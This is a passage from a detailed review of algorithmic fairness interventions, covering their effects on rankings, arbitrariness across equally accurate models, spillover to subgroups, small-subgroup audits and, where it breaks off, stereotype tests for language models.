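Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. If nobody ties, the share of pairs whose order is reversed is (1 − τ) / 2. The table gives that share for pairs within the disadvantaged group before the slash and within the advantaged group after it.

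| | LFR | Disparate impact remover | Adversarial debiasing | Meta fair classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 50% / 48% | 14% / 12% | 11% / 9% | 18% / 17% |
| Compas | 42% / 23% | 6% / 2% | 4% / 3% | 5% / 3% |
| Dutch | 50% / 50% | under 1% / under 1% | 9% / 4% | 8% / 11% |
| Law | 19% / 24% | 6% / 7% | 5% / 5% | 94% / 87% |
| Pupils | 38% / 39% | 5% / 5% | 13% / 16% | 8% / 10% |

The disparate impact remover keeps the members of each group in the same order on every feature it edits, but a model trained on the edited features can still rank people differently, as happened on the Adult dataset.

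All four methods train a new model, and Goethals and colleagues don't report how many pairs a retrained baseline would reverse. The Dutch results, unlike the Adult results, provide a partial control, because the disparate impact remover reversed under 1% of pairs. Retraining therefore probably explains little of the 9% that adversarial debiasing reversed among women in the Dutch data.

The strangest result, from the meta fair classifier on the law data, is more likely due to a swapped label somewhere in the software than to chance. Goethals and colleagues take it as a sign of how random the effects can be, but a random shuffle would reverse about half the pairs, and the classifier reversed nine in ten. Its AUC was 0.12, and reversing its ranking would give 0.88, the same as the baseline.

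Reordering can improve a ranking. On Adult, adversarial debiasing raised the AUC from 0.811 to 0.834 among women and from 0.826 to 0.843 among men. It lowered both groups' AUC on the pupil data, though that dataset is small. On Compas, Dutch and the law data, excluding LFR and the upside-down ranking, no group's AUC changed by more than 0.006. The methods reversed up to 11% of pairs there, but the new order was about as accurate as the old one. These comparisons assume that the recorded outcomes are right. If the records are biased within groups, which is the case where the ordering theorem allows reordering, a ranking with a lower AUC could be fairer.

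One reason for reordering is that a model may have to raise women's selection rate without using sex in its decisions. It can then only reward features that are more common among women, which moves women who lack them down the ranking and men who have them up. Human decision-makers do the same under similar constraints. Zitzewitz (2025), in *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets*, describes how in 2006 the University of California, Los Angeles, faced both a state ban on affirmative action and protests over its low enrolment of black students. The university redesigned its admissions process, and decisions within each group shifted towards applicants who resembled those from under-represented minorities.

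### Comparing methods at the same selection rate

In the Adult data, 23.9% of people have a high income. The share that each method selected ranged from 0.5% to 39.3%.

| Adult | Selection rate | Selection gap (men minus women) | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 24.7% | 26.0 points | 80.6% | 0.843 |
| LFR | 0.5% | 0.5 | 76.6% | 0.623 |
| Disparate impact remover | 17.4% | 16.4 | 82.5% | 0.850 |
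| Adversarial debiasing | 16.1% | 9.0 | 82.0% | 0.847 |
| Meta fair classifier | 17.8% | 13.9 | 81.0% | 0.826 |
| Reject option | 39.3% | 5.5 | 72.8% | 0.843 |
| Equalized odds processing | 15.1% | 4.6 | 77.0% | 0.843 |
| Threshold optimisation | 16.7% | 0.5 | 79.3% | 0.843 |

LFR and threshold optimisation produce the same gap, but LFR does so by refusing almost everyone. Its accuracy of 76.6% is barely higher than the 76.1% that refusing everyone would achieve.

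LFR's scores are worse than its gap suggests. Its AUC was about 0.50 within each sex, no better than a random order, but 0.62 overall. The scores must therefore have ranked men above women and done little else. An employer who lowered the cutoff to fill 24% of places would give nearly all of them to men. LFR produced a similar result on Compas, where the selection gap between white and black defendants was 87 points, compared with 38 for the baseline.

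These results are for untuned settings. In Krco and colleagues' experiment on Adult, LFR selected 17% to 18% of each sex, and the reject option selected about 9% of people, compared with 39.3% here. A method's name is therefore a poor guide to how many people it will select.

When methods have different selection rates, their accuracy reflects both how many people they select and how well they rank them. The reject option is 7.8 points less accurate than the baseline but uses the same scores, so none of that loss comes from a worse ranking. Most organisations also have a roughly fixed number of places, so they would have to move the cutoffs anyway. Goethals and colleagues therefore recommend judging the ranking first and setting cutoffs afterwards.

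For the college with 35 places, that would mean setting cutoffs so that every method accepts 21 men and 14 women, then comparing which applicants each method accepts. Any differences would come from the ordering alone. Goethals and colleagues favour AUC for comparing the rankings, but AUC counts every pair equally, including pairs far from the cutoff, even though a college that accepts a third of its applicants doesn't need the bottom half in the right order.

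### Equally good models that disagree

*Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) shows that a fairness requirement can increase predictive multiplicity, the disagreement between equally good models, even though it rules some models out.

For the lender in the first example, demographic parity rules out the baseline, which is the most accurate model. The stricter and looser models tie as the most accurate of those left, but they disagree about at least 40 of the 200 applicants. Long and colleagues construct a similar example with a single cutoff for everybody. The most accurate cutoff violates the fairness limit, and the two best cutoffs that meet the limit are equally accurate, one higher and one lower. The developer's choice between these two determines the outcome for everyone who scores between them.

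They also prove how bad the disagreement can get. Ten models can each be 90% accurate in every group while making their mistakes about a different tenth of each group. All ten are then equally accurate and perfectly fair by the measure of equal accuracy across groups, but every person gets the wrong decision from one of them. The proof shows that such a set of models can exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

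Long and colleagues trained ten baseline models from different random seeds and applied fairness interventions to each. They used the Adult dataset, data on 14,509 American high school students, and a sample of 50,000 candidates for Brazil's college entrance exam. On the Brazilian data, the interventions cut the average gap in true and false positive rates from 28 points to 4, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. Although the fair models looked similar on the usual measures, on one of the student tasks only about half the students got consistent predictions from them, and for 20% the prediction was close to a coin flip.

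How much the models disagreed depended on the method. Models corrected by leveraging, a post-processing method, agreed on 90% of people. With EGR, the disagreement was about the same whether the fairness limit was tight or loose. This suggests that much of it comes from EGR's use of a randomised mix of classifiers, and less from the fairness goal. EGR was also the least stable method in the ten-run test by Krco and colleagues.

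The comparison with the baselines probably exaggerates the increase. Long and colleagues plot how much each person's score varies between models. A baseline might score a student at 0.49 in one run and 0.51 in the next, which flips the decision but adds very little variation. Most scores from the interventions are at or near 0 or 1, so the same flip counts as the largest variation possible. Counting flipped decisions before and after the intervention would be a fairer test.

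Their remedy is to average the scores of many fair models. They prove that if two people each average m independently trained models, the probability that their averages for an applicant differ by ν or more is at most

4 × exp(−ν² × m / 2)

The guarantee is weak for small m. Keeping the chance of a difference of 0.2 below 5% would take about 220 models. Results were better in the experiments, where the variation in scores fell to the baseline's level with 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on the American data. The fairness gap also stayed small, although nothing guarantees that it will.

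But steadier scores don't always mean steadier decisions. Suppose a student's models split evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging 30 of them shrinks the variation from 0.5 to about 0.09, but the average lies close to the cutoff of 0.5, and another 30 models could easily put the student on the other side. Averaging does give a stable decision for a student whom 80% of the models accept. Long and colleagues' theorem about decisions therefore assumes that few students have averaged scores near the cutoff, as those with evenly split models do.

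### Who is exposed to the coin toss

Some interventions use chance deliberately. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Fairness Interventions Are Arbitrary*, examined popular randomised methods from standard fairness toolkits. They found that members of different groups may face different risks of an arbitrary decision, and that the pattern varies by method.

The college's equalized odds rule shows how such a difference can arise. It decides 42 of the 60 men's applications by coin toss, so a man has a 70% risk that chance will settle his application, and a woman has none. If the score had predicted women's results better than men's, the rule would have tossed coins for women instead.

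The version of equalized odds processing that Goethals and colleagues tested also picks people at random within each group and flips the decisions about them, regardless of their scores. Someone near the top of the ranking can lose a place, and the people affected can differ with every run. Kendall's tau doesn't capture these changes, because the scores stay the same. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) objects that such schemes pick the people affected by luck, instead of picking those the model is least sure about.

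### Removing race compared with resampling the data

In *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024) control for chance, which the other experiments do not. They studied a selective, engineering-focused American university that ranks applicants by machine so that staff can read the most promising files first. In 2023 the US Supreme Court banned the use of race in admissions. Removing race from the model widened group differences and was not meant to narrow them, but researchers could measure any intervention's effect on individuals in the same way.

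Lee and colleagues trained a model on 44,293 applications from three years to predict who would be admitted, and tested it on 15,540 from the following year. The top fifth of applicants in the model's ranking formed the pool for early reading. When the model included race, 53% of this pool came from under-represented minorities, who made up 16% of all applicants and 51% of those admitted. Removing the 12 features that record race and ethnicity lowered the share to 20%. The pool's average test score rose from the 97.0th percentile to the 97.8th, a difference of roughly ten points on the SAT.

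Leaving race out of a model can also reorder people within a racial group. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) reports a simulation of college admissions that used data on a nationally representative sample of American teenagers. The race-blind model misranked black students because test scores and other predictors relate to college success differently for black and white students.

To measure chance, Lee and colleagues trained each model 1,000 times, each time on a random resample of the same applications. They then calculated each applicant's self-consistency, the probability that two of the models agree about whether the applicant belongs in the top pool:

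self-consistency = 1 − 2 × M₀ × M₁ / (M × (M − 1))

M is the number of models, M₁ is the number that put the applicant in the pool, and M₀ is the number that don't. The result is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. Lee and colleagues call an outcome consistent if the result is at least 0.95, which requires about 97.5% of the models to agree.

| Share of applicants | With race | Without race |
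|---|---|---|
| Consistently in the top pool | 9% | 5% |
| Consistently outside it | 60% | 53% |
| Dependent on the resample | 31% | 42% |

The pool holds 20% of applicants, so even with race included, more than half of its members were there partly because of chance in the resampling. Without race, the share was about three quarters.

Lee and colleagues mixed 500 models that used race with 500 that did not, to separate the effect of the policy from the effect of chance. Disagreement was 39% higher among the models without race than among those with it. In the mixed set, it was 66% higher than among the models with race and 19% higher than among those without.

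The mixed set understates the effect of the policy because about half of its pairs contain two models of the same kind. The published ratios imply that a model that uses race and one that doesn't disagree about 2.1 times as often as two resampled models that both use it. Resampling alone would therefore change nearly half as many outcomes as the policy change. A researcher who compared one model from before the ban with one from after it would attribute all the changed outcomes to the ban.

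Removing race made outcomes depend more on chance for several groups, including Hispanic, Asian, white and multiracial applicants. Outcomes for black applicants depended slightly less on chance, because the models without race more consistently left these applicants out of the top pool. A group therefore does not always benefit when its outcomes depend less on chance.

The study covers the order in which staff read applications, not the final decisions. Lee and colleagues assume that the order matters because staff fill places as they read. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that there is little evidence on whether arbitrariness in models reaches real decisions. To provide some, it sets out a field experiment in college admissions in which a reviewer sees scores from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random.

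### Whether arbitrary selection is unfair

Long and colleagues consider avoiding arbitrariness part of avoiding discrimination. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that a single arbitrary decision by an employer or lender usually doesn't wrong anyone.

They consider three things "arbitrary" could mean in this complaint. If it means unpredictable, applicants have no general right to a predictable process, although they may have a claim if an employer announced criteria and they relied on them. If it means that no rule governs the decision, the complaint fails because an algorithm is a rule. If it means that the tool serves the lender's aims badly, the lender has no duty to its applicants to pursue its own profit efficiently.

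Creel and Hellman answer the objection that like cases deserve like treatment by arguing that people are alike only with respect to some purpose. If a tool for finding good workers picks one of two equally good workers and rejects the other, the complaint is again that the tool is worse than it might be. They allow for exceptions such as criminal justice, where people have a separate right to an accurate decision.

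Their verdict changes when an arbitrary rule is applied at scale. If many employers use the same tool, or tools trained on the same data, the same person can be rejected by all of them. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. They cite a 2021 report that over a third of the Fortune 100 companies used the same firm to screen candidates.

Their remedy is to keep a set of equally good models and pick one at random for each decision instead of averaging them. Suppose 60% of the good models would refuse a certain borrower. If five lenders each average many such models, all five will probably refuse. If each lender independently picks a model at random, the borrower has a 92% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.6⁵). Random choice also keeps the fairness target. For example, if every model in the set selects men and women at equal rates, picking among them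 at random does too, whereas a cutoff on averaged scores may not. But an applicant to a single college gains nothing from random choice and may prefer the averaged model because its decisions are easier to explain and reproduce.

Creel and Hellman's argument works best for models that are equally good in every respect that matters. The lender's stricter and looser models don't meet that condition, because they are equally accurate but treat men and women differently. A lender that picks one without comparing these effects is deciding who will be worse off for the sake of fairness, without giving a reason.

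According to Long and colleagues, Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) see multiplicity as an opportunity because when many models are equally accurate, a developer can choose the one that is fairest or easiest to interpret, and then has a reason for the choice. This leaves fewer models to choose from, but the tied models in Long and colleagues' experiments have already passed a fairness test.

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue for open lotteries when jobs or medicines are scarce and it is unclear who deserves them most. They say a procedure with some randomness takes better account of everyone's claim. In Lee and colleagues' model with race, about 9 of every 100 applicants are always in the top pool and 60 never are. The other 31 compete for 11 places, so an equal lottery would give each of them a 35% chance.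 A weighted lottery could give each a chance equal to the share of models that place them in the top pool. A university that trains one model on one sample already runs something close to an undisclosed version of the weighted lottery.

Such a lottery among applicants whom the models can't tell apart reduces accuracy only slightly, because there is little information to lose. The coin toss for equalized odds, by contrast, discards information the college has, and half of its qualified men are turned away even though their scores set them apart.

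Lotteries can't correct an error that all the models share. If the records undervalue black women, models trained on resamples of those records will tend to undervalue them too, and a lottery weighted by those models would give black women too small a chance every time.

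## Audits of subgroups defined by more than one attribute

An intervention that narrows the gap between men and women can also narrow or widen the gap between black and white people. Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) measured this spillover in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes* by targeting one protected attribute with each of 11 interventions and checking the gap on a second, untargeted attribute.

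The study used the Adult and Compas datasets, one dataset of credit card customers and two on healthcare use. Each has two protected attributes, giving ten tasks. With four types of model and three gap measures, the study tested each intervention in 120 scenarios and averaged the results over 20 runs. In another 60 scenarios, it applied each intervention to both attributes at once and measured the largest gap between any two of the four intersectional subgroups.

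| Intervention | Ignored gap widened | Ignored gap widened, large and significant effect | Largest subgroup gap narrowed when both attributes were treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairSMOTE | 88.3% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| Reject option | 85.0% | 68.3% | 6.7% |
| Meta fair classifier | 81.7% | 69.2% | 28.3% |
| Prejudice remover | 70.8% | 45.0% | 75.0% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 64.2% | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Disparate impact remover | 54.2% | 1.7% | 68.3% |
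| FairMask | 50.0% | 18.3% | 93.3% |
| Reweighing | 49.2% | 2.5% | 90.0% |
| Calibrated equalized odds | 37.5% | 4.2% | 61.7% |
| MAAT | 29.2% | 4.2% | 98.3% |
| Equalized odds processing | 22.5% | 3.3% | 85.0% |

On average, the gap on the attribute an intervention ignored widened in 57.5% of scenarios. This figure counts any widening, however small, so an intervention with no effect on that attribute would score about 50%. Reweighing and the disparate impact remover score close to that. The rate of large, significant widening is a better guide. It averages 29.1%, and five interventions account for about nine tenths of those cases. MAAT and equalized odds processing seldom widened the gap, so they probably narrowed it more often than not.

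Using the reject option, which overrides the least certain predictions, to reduce sex bias can increase racial bias. White women and non-white men each have one advantaged and one disadvantaged trait, so predictions about them tend to be uncertain. When the method targets sex, it approves women and refuses men whose predictions are uncertain. Many of the approved women are white and many of the refused men are non-white, so the racial gap grows. FairSMOTE causes harm through the training data, since adding records to balance the sexes can leave the data less balanced by race.

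Chen and colleagues also suggest that spillover depends on how closely the two attributes are related. If every man were white and every woman black, closing one gap would close the other. Across the ten tasks, harm was rarer where the two advantaged traits tended to occur together (rank correlation −0.64). But the traits were only weakly related in every dataset, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.10. Correlation also can't be the only factor, because the two healthcare datasets have almost the same correlation, yet the ignored gap widened in about 69% of scenarios in one and 50% in the other.

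MAAT, FairMask and reweighing narrowed the largest subgroup gap in at least 90% of scenarios when they treated both attributes together. Treating the attributes one after the other would not be equivalent, because new weights for race can undo the earlier weights for sex. The average loss of accuracy relative to the baseline rose only slightly, from 2.1% with one attribute to 2.4% with two. The loss in F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, rose from 0.8% to 1.7%.

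The largest gap doesn't show which subgroup gained, but in the 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, the lowest-ranked subgroup gained most often. Newer methods also seem to cause less spillover. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) reports that LTDD, FairMask and MirrorFair worsened bias on the ignored attribute by no more than 5%, far less than FairSMOTE did.

### How often a rerun looks like harm

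These percentages all lack a rerun baseline, which is the same measure calculated for a procedure repeated with only a different random seed or data sample. Tomar's audit of American census records, first posted in June 2025 and revised in July 2026, includes such a baseline.

Tomar audited four yes-or-no predictions, about income, employment, public health coverage and residential mobility. Tomar tested models on later years and on states left out of training, with five random seeds, for 560 combinations in all. Nine racial categories and two sexes give 18 possible subgroups.

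Two of the four interventions, reweighing and threshold optimisation for equalized odds, are familiar. The other two add synthetic records by blending existing ones that have the same outcome. Feature mixing blends records from different states and years, and protected-group mixing blends records from different demographic groups.

Tomar looked only at cases where an intervention had narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one percentage point, which would count as a success in an ordinary audit. A case counted as hidden harm if the matching gap between race-and-sex subgroups grew by at least one point, or if accuracy in the worst-off subgroup fell by at least half a point. For the rerun baseline, Tomar applied the same rule to pairs of baseline models that differed only in their seed, treating one model in each pair as the intervention.

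The last column of the table covers only cases where the worst-off subgroup's accuracy fell. A group's balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the group's qualified members and its accuracy on the unqualified members.

| | Apparent successes | Hidden harm | Hidden harm, using balanced accuracy | A different subgroup became worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rerun | 2,714 | 55.0% | 50.2% | 58.4% |
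| Reweighing | 4,346 | 29.6% | 26.0% | 25.6% |
| Feature mixing | 4,829 | 36.2% | 40.5% | 32.1% |
| Protected-group mixing | 6,832 | 65.4% | 46.8% | 40.7% |
| Threshold optimisation | 15,147 | 94.2% | 74.6% | 73.4% |
| All four interventions | 31,154 | 69.9% | 56.5% | 61.9% |

Rerunning the baseline, with no fairness goal, triggered the rule 55.0% of the time (first row), so the 69.9% for interventions is not enough to show that they usually help women or black people at the expense of some smaller subgroup. The rule is easy to trigger because, with a dozen subgroups, the lowest accuracy and the widest gap both vary from run to run. A fall in the lowest accuracy flagged 41.7% of the reruns, and a wider gap flagged 26.8%.

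Most of the excess comes from threshold optimisation, which accounted for almost half of the cases. The other three interventions had a combined rate of 46.9%, below the rerun baseline. One of them, protected-group mixing, was above the baseline on its own, at 65.4%, although Tomar treats the three as a block. It fell below the baseline only when Tomar switched to balanced accuracy.

A low rate doesn't prove that reweighing is safer than doing nothing. Tomar compared each intervention with a baseline model on the same records, but the reruns also drew different records. Reruns on identical records would vary less, so the true benchmark for reweighing is probably lower than 55.0%. The same correction would make threshold optimisation look worse.

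Where the worst-off subgroup's accuracy fell, the median fall was 12.3 points with threshold optimisation and between 1.4 and 2.3 points with the other methods. Replacing the logistic regression with a random forest hardly changed the rates of hidden harm, which were 69.4% overall and 93.5% for threshold optimisation.

### A general loss, and a moving worst-off subgroup

Threshold optimisation lowered accuracy by an average of 13.3 points, both for the whole population and for the worst-off subgroup. These equal losses don't fit the idea that it moves harm onto one subgroup, which one might infer from the rate of 94.2%.

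Part of the fall arises because threshold optimisation was set to maximise balanced accuracy, while the other methods were set to maximise plain accuracy. Refusing every member of a mostly unqualified group scores well on plain accuracy but only 50% on balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy fell less for the worst-off subgroup (3.2 points) than for the population as a whole (5.7 points).

These comparisons take the lowest accuracy before and the lowest after, which may belong to different subgroups, so Tomar also compared each subgroup's accuracy under the two models. The subgroup that lost the most accuracy typically lost 7.6 points more than the population did. But some subgroup always loses the most, and comparing two runs of the baseline gave a gap of 5.6 points. In balanced accuracy, the gap was 5.6 points for threshold optimisation and 6.2 for the baseline rerun.

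Tomar concludes that the method levelled down across all subgroups, as expected from the geometry of equalized odds. The balanced figures support this conclusion better than the plain figures, which still show an excess of two points. A subgroup could still have gained approvals while its accuracy fell.

Few auditors would recommend a model that loses 13 points of accuracy. Tomar's selection rule allows a loss of at most one point, and only 256 of threshold optimisation's 15,147 apparent successes (1.7%) met it. Hidden harm occurred in 61.7% of those, with a 95% confidence interval of 53.5% to 70.1%. The interval includes the rerun baseline of 55.0%, so the rate can't be distinguished from chance, but 256 cases are too few to rule out a rate well above the baseline.

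Threshold optimisation did differ from reruns in one respect. When it lowered the worst-off subgroup's accuracy, a different subgroup was worst off afterwards in 73.4% of cases, compared with 58.4% for reruns, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. About 15 of the 73 percentage points are therefore an effect of the method. The 58.4% matters just as much to anyone who reads an audit, because running the program again would often have changed which subgroup was named as worst off.

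### When the group with the gap is the wrong one to correct

Measuring a gap, even a stable one, doesn't identify its cause. Models that diagnose chest X-rays often work better for one sex than the other, and which sex does better depends on the disease. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray*, tested whether breast tissue caused these gaps, because it can leave the lungs underexposed in the image. They concluded that the gaps came mainly from features of the datasets. Balancing the numbers of men and women in the training data did not remove all of the gaps.

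Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found one such feature. They grouped images that the model represented similarly and examined the groups on which it performed best and worst. For pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, the groups differed in how many patients had a chest drain, a tube used to treat the condition. The model predicted pneumothorax with more confidence when the image showed a drain, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax. It had learned to recognise the treatment, which does not help identify the condition in patients who have yet to be diagnosed.

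In one dataset, 49.5% of men with pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 42.8% of women with pneumothorax. In a second dataset, the sexes differed instead among patients without pneumothorax, where 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. There, the model's AUC differed significantly between the sexes (p < 0.001), but the difference was no longer significant (p > 0.1) when Olesen and colleagues equalised the share of men and women with drains in the test images.

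For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the misleading clue seems to have been the wires of a heart monitor (ECG). Among patients without the disease, wires appeared in 95% of the sampled images from the group the model handled worst and 10% of those from the group it handled best. Among patients with the disease, they appeared in 50% of images from the worst group and 99% from the best. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for drains, because Olesen and colleagues labelled these images themselves, without medical training, and didn't check whether equalising how often wires appeared closed the gap between the sexes.

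Alloula, Jones, Glocker and Papież modelled the misleading correlation in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* on this case. They built such a correlation into four datasets and trained 306 models. In the chest X-ray dataset, the models were trained to detect fluid around the lungs, which was correlated with having a pacemaker. Whether patients had a pacemaker matched whether they had fluid for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other in the training images, but the two were unrelated in the test images. The other datasets contain handwritten digits, CelebA faces and online comments.

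On data like its training set, a model that looked only for the pacemaker would be correct for about 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. An auditor who saw this 15-point gap might rebalance the data by sex, but that would change nothing because the data already contain equal numbers of men and women, with equal rates of disease. The model could still be correct 87.5% of the time by looking only for the pacemaker.

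Suppose the auditor instead divides the images into four groups, by whether the patient has a pacemaker and whether the patient has the disease, and gives each group the same weight. The pacemaker then predicts the disease correctly only half the time, so the model has to learn something else. Four in five of the images that break the false link between pacemaker and disease still come from one sex. Adding sex to the grouping, which makes eight groups, corrects this imbalance too.

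The next table gives the averages over the four datasets for resampling and for training on the highest-loss group. The accuracies and gaps are for the attribute that showed the disparity, which is sex in the X-ray data.

| Groups used by the intervention | Accuracy, worse-off group | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline model) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| The attribute that shows the gap | 69.4% | 7.2 |
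| False clue and outcome | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| All three together | 79.2% | 2.0 |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 |

Correcting for the attribute that showed the gap worked no better than correcting for randomly drawn groups. Both corrections look slightly worse than doing nothing, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. There is stronger evidence that the interventions harmed overall performance. Grouping by that attribute lowered the AUC in 10 of 16 experiments, which covered four interventions on four datasets, and in one case the drop was 0.14. Random groups generally lowered performance too, so some of the harm probably comes from the interventions themselves.

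Alloula and colleagues conclude that a gap between two groups is not enough reason to correct by those groups, and that it may be better not to intervene when the cause is unknown. Their experiment suits this argument unusually well because they planted the false clue and knew it would be absent from the test data. They did not study groups that are under-represented or whose labels are wrong. A hospital whose data has either problem could still have good reason to correct by sex.

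### Adding data about a subgroup

When a model does badly on a subgroup, collecting more data about that subgroup seems an obvious remedy. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this with records from 12 American hospitals whose data include intensive care records. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 patients and tested it on 400. They then added as many as 1,000 more patients to the training data, either from the same hospital or from another one.

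The results differed between subgroups at the same hospital. At one hospital, adding data from any source raised accuracy overall and for white and black patients, but nearly always lowered it for patients recorded as "other". At a second, accuracy improved overall and for white patients, but sometimes fell sharply for black patients. Sometimes this happened even when the added data came from that hospital itself.

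Tan and colleagues tried several rules for choosing which data to add to the training set. Accuracy for the subgroup did not reliably improve when they raised its share of the data, added as many of its members as possible, or chose patients who resembled those at the test hospital.

The best predictor was the mean discrepancy, the difference between the predicted and actual shares of a subgroup that have the outcome. If 10% of a subgroup die and the model predicts that 2% will, it must be wrong about at least 8% of them, so its accuracy for that subgroup can't exceed 92%. Data that reduced this discrepancy tended to raise accuracy for minority subgroups. The link is partly arithmetic, however, because the discrepancy is the difference between the shares of false positives and false negatives, while the error rate is their sum. A model can therefore have a discrepancy of zero and still make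 many errors of both kinds.

Tan and colleagues also recalibrated the models, which means adjusting the scores so that, for example, 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. With the best choice of added data, accuracy for black patients rose by 4.2 points without recalibration and 3.4 with it. With the worst choice, it fell by 4.1 points without recalibration and 5.9 with it. The range with recalibration was wider for patients recorded as "other", from a gain of 8.7 points to a loss of 13.0. They say that combining added data with recalibration also improves the worst outcomes, but their averages show this improvement only for white patients.

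Much of this volatility could be chance. One hospital had 41 black patients among 2,762, so a test set of 400 would contain about six, and a single patient would change their accuracy by 17 points. The hospital where results worsened for "other" patients would have about 21 of them in its test set. In a second database, which Tan and colleagues used to predict deaths in hospital, adding emergency patients to the data on urgent admissions lowered accuracy for black patients by 4.2 points. There were only 17 patients in that group, so the drop is equivalent to less than one patient. The study gives good reason to doubt that more data automatically helps a subgroup, but its evidence that more data harms one is weaker.

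### Subgroups too small to judge

Whether a subgroup is too small to audit depends on how common the decision is. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many members of a subgroup a model would have to refuse before the difference from everyone else became statistically significant. If the model refuses half of all applicants, it would have to refuse nine members of a subgroup of ten. If it refuses 90% of all applicants, a subgroup needs at least 35 members for the difference to be significant, even if the model refuses all of them. If 35 people each had a 90% chance of refusal, they would all be refused by chance about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵ ≈ 0.025).

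The college in the earlier examples accepts 35% of its applicants, and 16 of the applicants are black women. A fair process would reject all 16 only about 0.1% of the time, so chance would be a poor explanation if that happened. If the college accepted two of them, their selection rate would be 12.5%, just over a third of the overall rate. But a fair process would accept two or fewer about 4.5% of the time, which is not quite rare enough to be significant in the usual two-sided test. An audit could therefore miss a large disadvantage because so few black women applied.

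Ferrara and colleagues therefore replace a fixed limit on the gap with a test that adapts to subgroup size. For large subgroups, it uses a standard formula for the margin of error. For small ones, it simulates many sets of selection rates consistent with the observed counts and checks whether zero lies within the middle 95% of the simulated gaps.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) applies the same idea to the size of the gap and to training. Its measure counts only the part of a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. A gap of 20 points with a confidence interval from 4 to 36 counts as 4, and one with an interval from −2 to 42 counts as zero. The accompanying training method puts little weight on gaps that could be noise, so that the model doesn't lose accuracy by correcting differences that aren't real. This protects against false alarms, but a subgroup too small for its disadvantage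 to be statistically clear gets little correction, and its score of zero is the same as that of a subgroup the model treats fairly.

Small subgroup sizes limit how well bias can be corrected, as well as how well it can be measured. In *MIFair* (2026), a fairness penalty narrowed the gaps between subgroups in the Adult data but couldn't remove all the bias affecting non-white subgroups, for which the probability estimates were less reliable.

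Many audits leave out the smallest subgroups. Tomar dropped any with fewer than 25 people in the test data. On average, that removed about six of the 18 race-and-sex subgroups, and 91% of the audit runs lost at least one. Even with 25 people, an observed selection rate of 35% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points. Němeček and colleagues accept that some subgroups are too small to evaluate but see value in checking all the others.

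New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers' bias audits to report selection ratios for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The implementing rules let auditors exclude any category with less than 2% of the data. Using a percentage is odd because a ratio's reliability depends mainly on the number of people in the category. An employer with 20,000 applicants could leave out a category of 399, while one with 500 applicants would have to include a category of ten.

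### Missing demographic labels

Many organisations don't know the race or sex of everyone they assess, so Tomar hid between 20% and 100% of the demographic labels from the interventions and checked whether the audit's recommended intervention changed. It changed in 37.3% of comparisons. When Tomar reran the audit with every label in place, it changed in 53.8%, partly because the reruns also sampled different records.

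Without any labels, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of cases, apparently more often than in a rerun. But reweighing has nothing to balance without labels, and protected-group mixing has no groups to mix, so both produced models identical to the baseline. The audit broke ties between identical models alphabetically and counted a different method name as a changed recommendation. When Tomar counted identical models as one, the figure fell to 43.7%.

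This is only partly reassuring, because Tomar hid the labels from the interventions but used the complete set to measure the gaps and choose a method. An organisation with incomplete records would be missing labels for those steps too. If a third of its applicants don't state their race, it can't calculate selection rates by race for that third or assume that they resemble the rest. Local Law 144 requires audits to state how many people are in unknown categories, which at least shows how large the problem might be.

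In the experiment by Alloula and colleagues, resampling and the highest-loss method lost some of their benefit once more than 10% of the labels for the useful groups were wrong. Even with half of them wrong, the worse-off group's accuracy was 74.1%, compared with 70.5% without an intervention. Labels for the attribute that caused the gap were therefore more useful, even with many errors, than perfect labels for the attribute used to detect it.

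Some methods avoid group labels during training. One that Alloula and colleagues tested trains a first model, then trains a second that gives extra weight to the cases the first got wrong. It still needs group labels to choose its settings. When the researchers chose the settings by overall accuracy instead, the method clearly improved on the baseline only for the handwritten digits.

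## Tests of bias reduction in language models

A language model estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. In many tests of its bias, researchers check whether the model assigns a higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to others, and whether an intervention changes that. These tests involve no decision about a person, so researchers can't compare selection rates.

### How the tests score stereotypes

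Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, used StereoSet, a test in which each example has an opening sentence and three possible continuations. For example, after "My neighbor is Hispanic", one continuation says that he doesn't speak English (the stereotype), another says that he went to college and is a teacher (the anti-stereotype), and the third is an irrelevant remark about dogs. Researchers calculate two percentages by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the three continuations.

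- Stereotype score (SS), the share of examples in which the stereotype is more probable than the anti-stereotype. The ideal is 50%.
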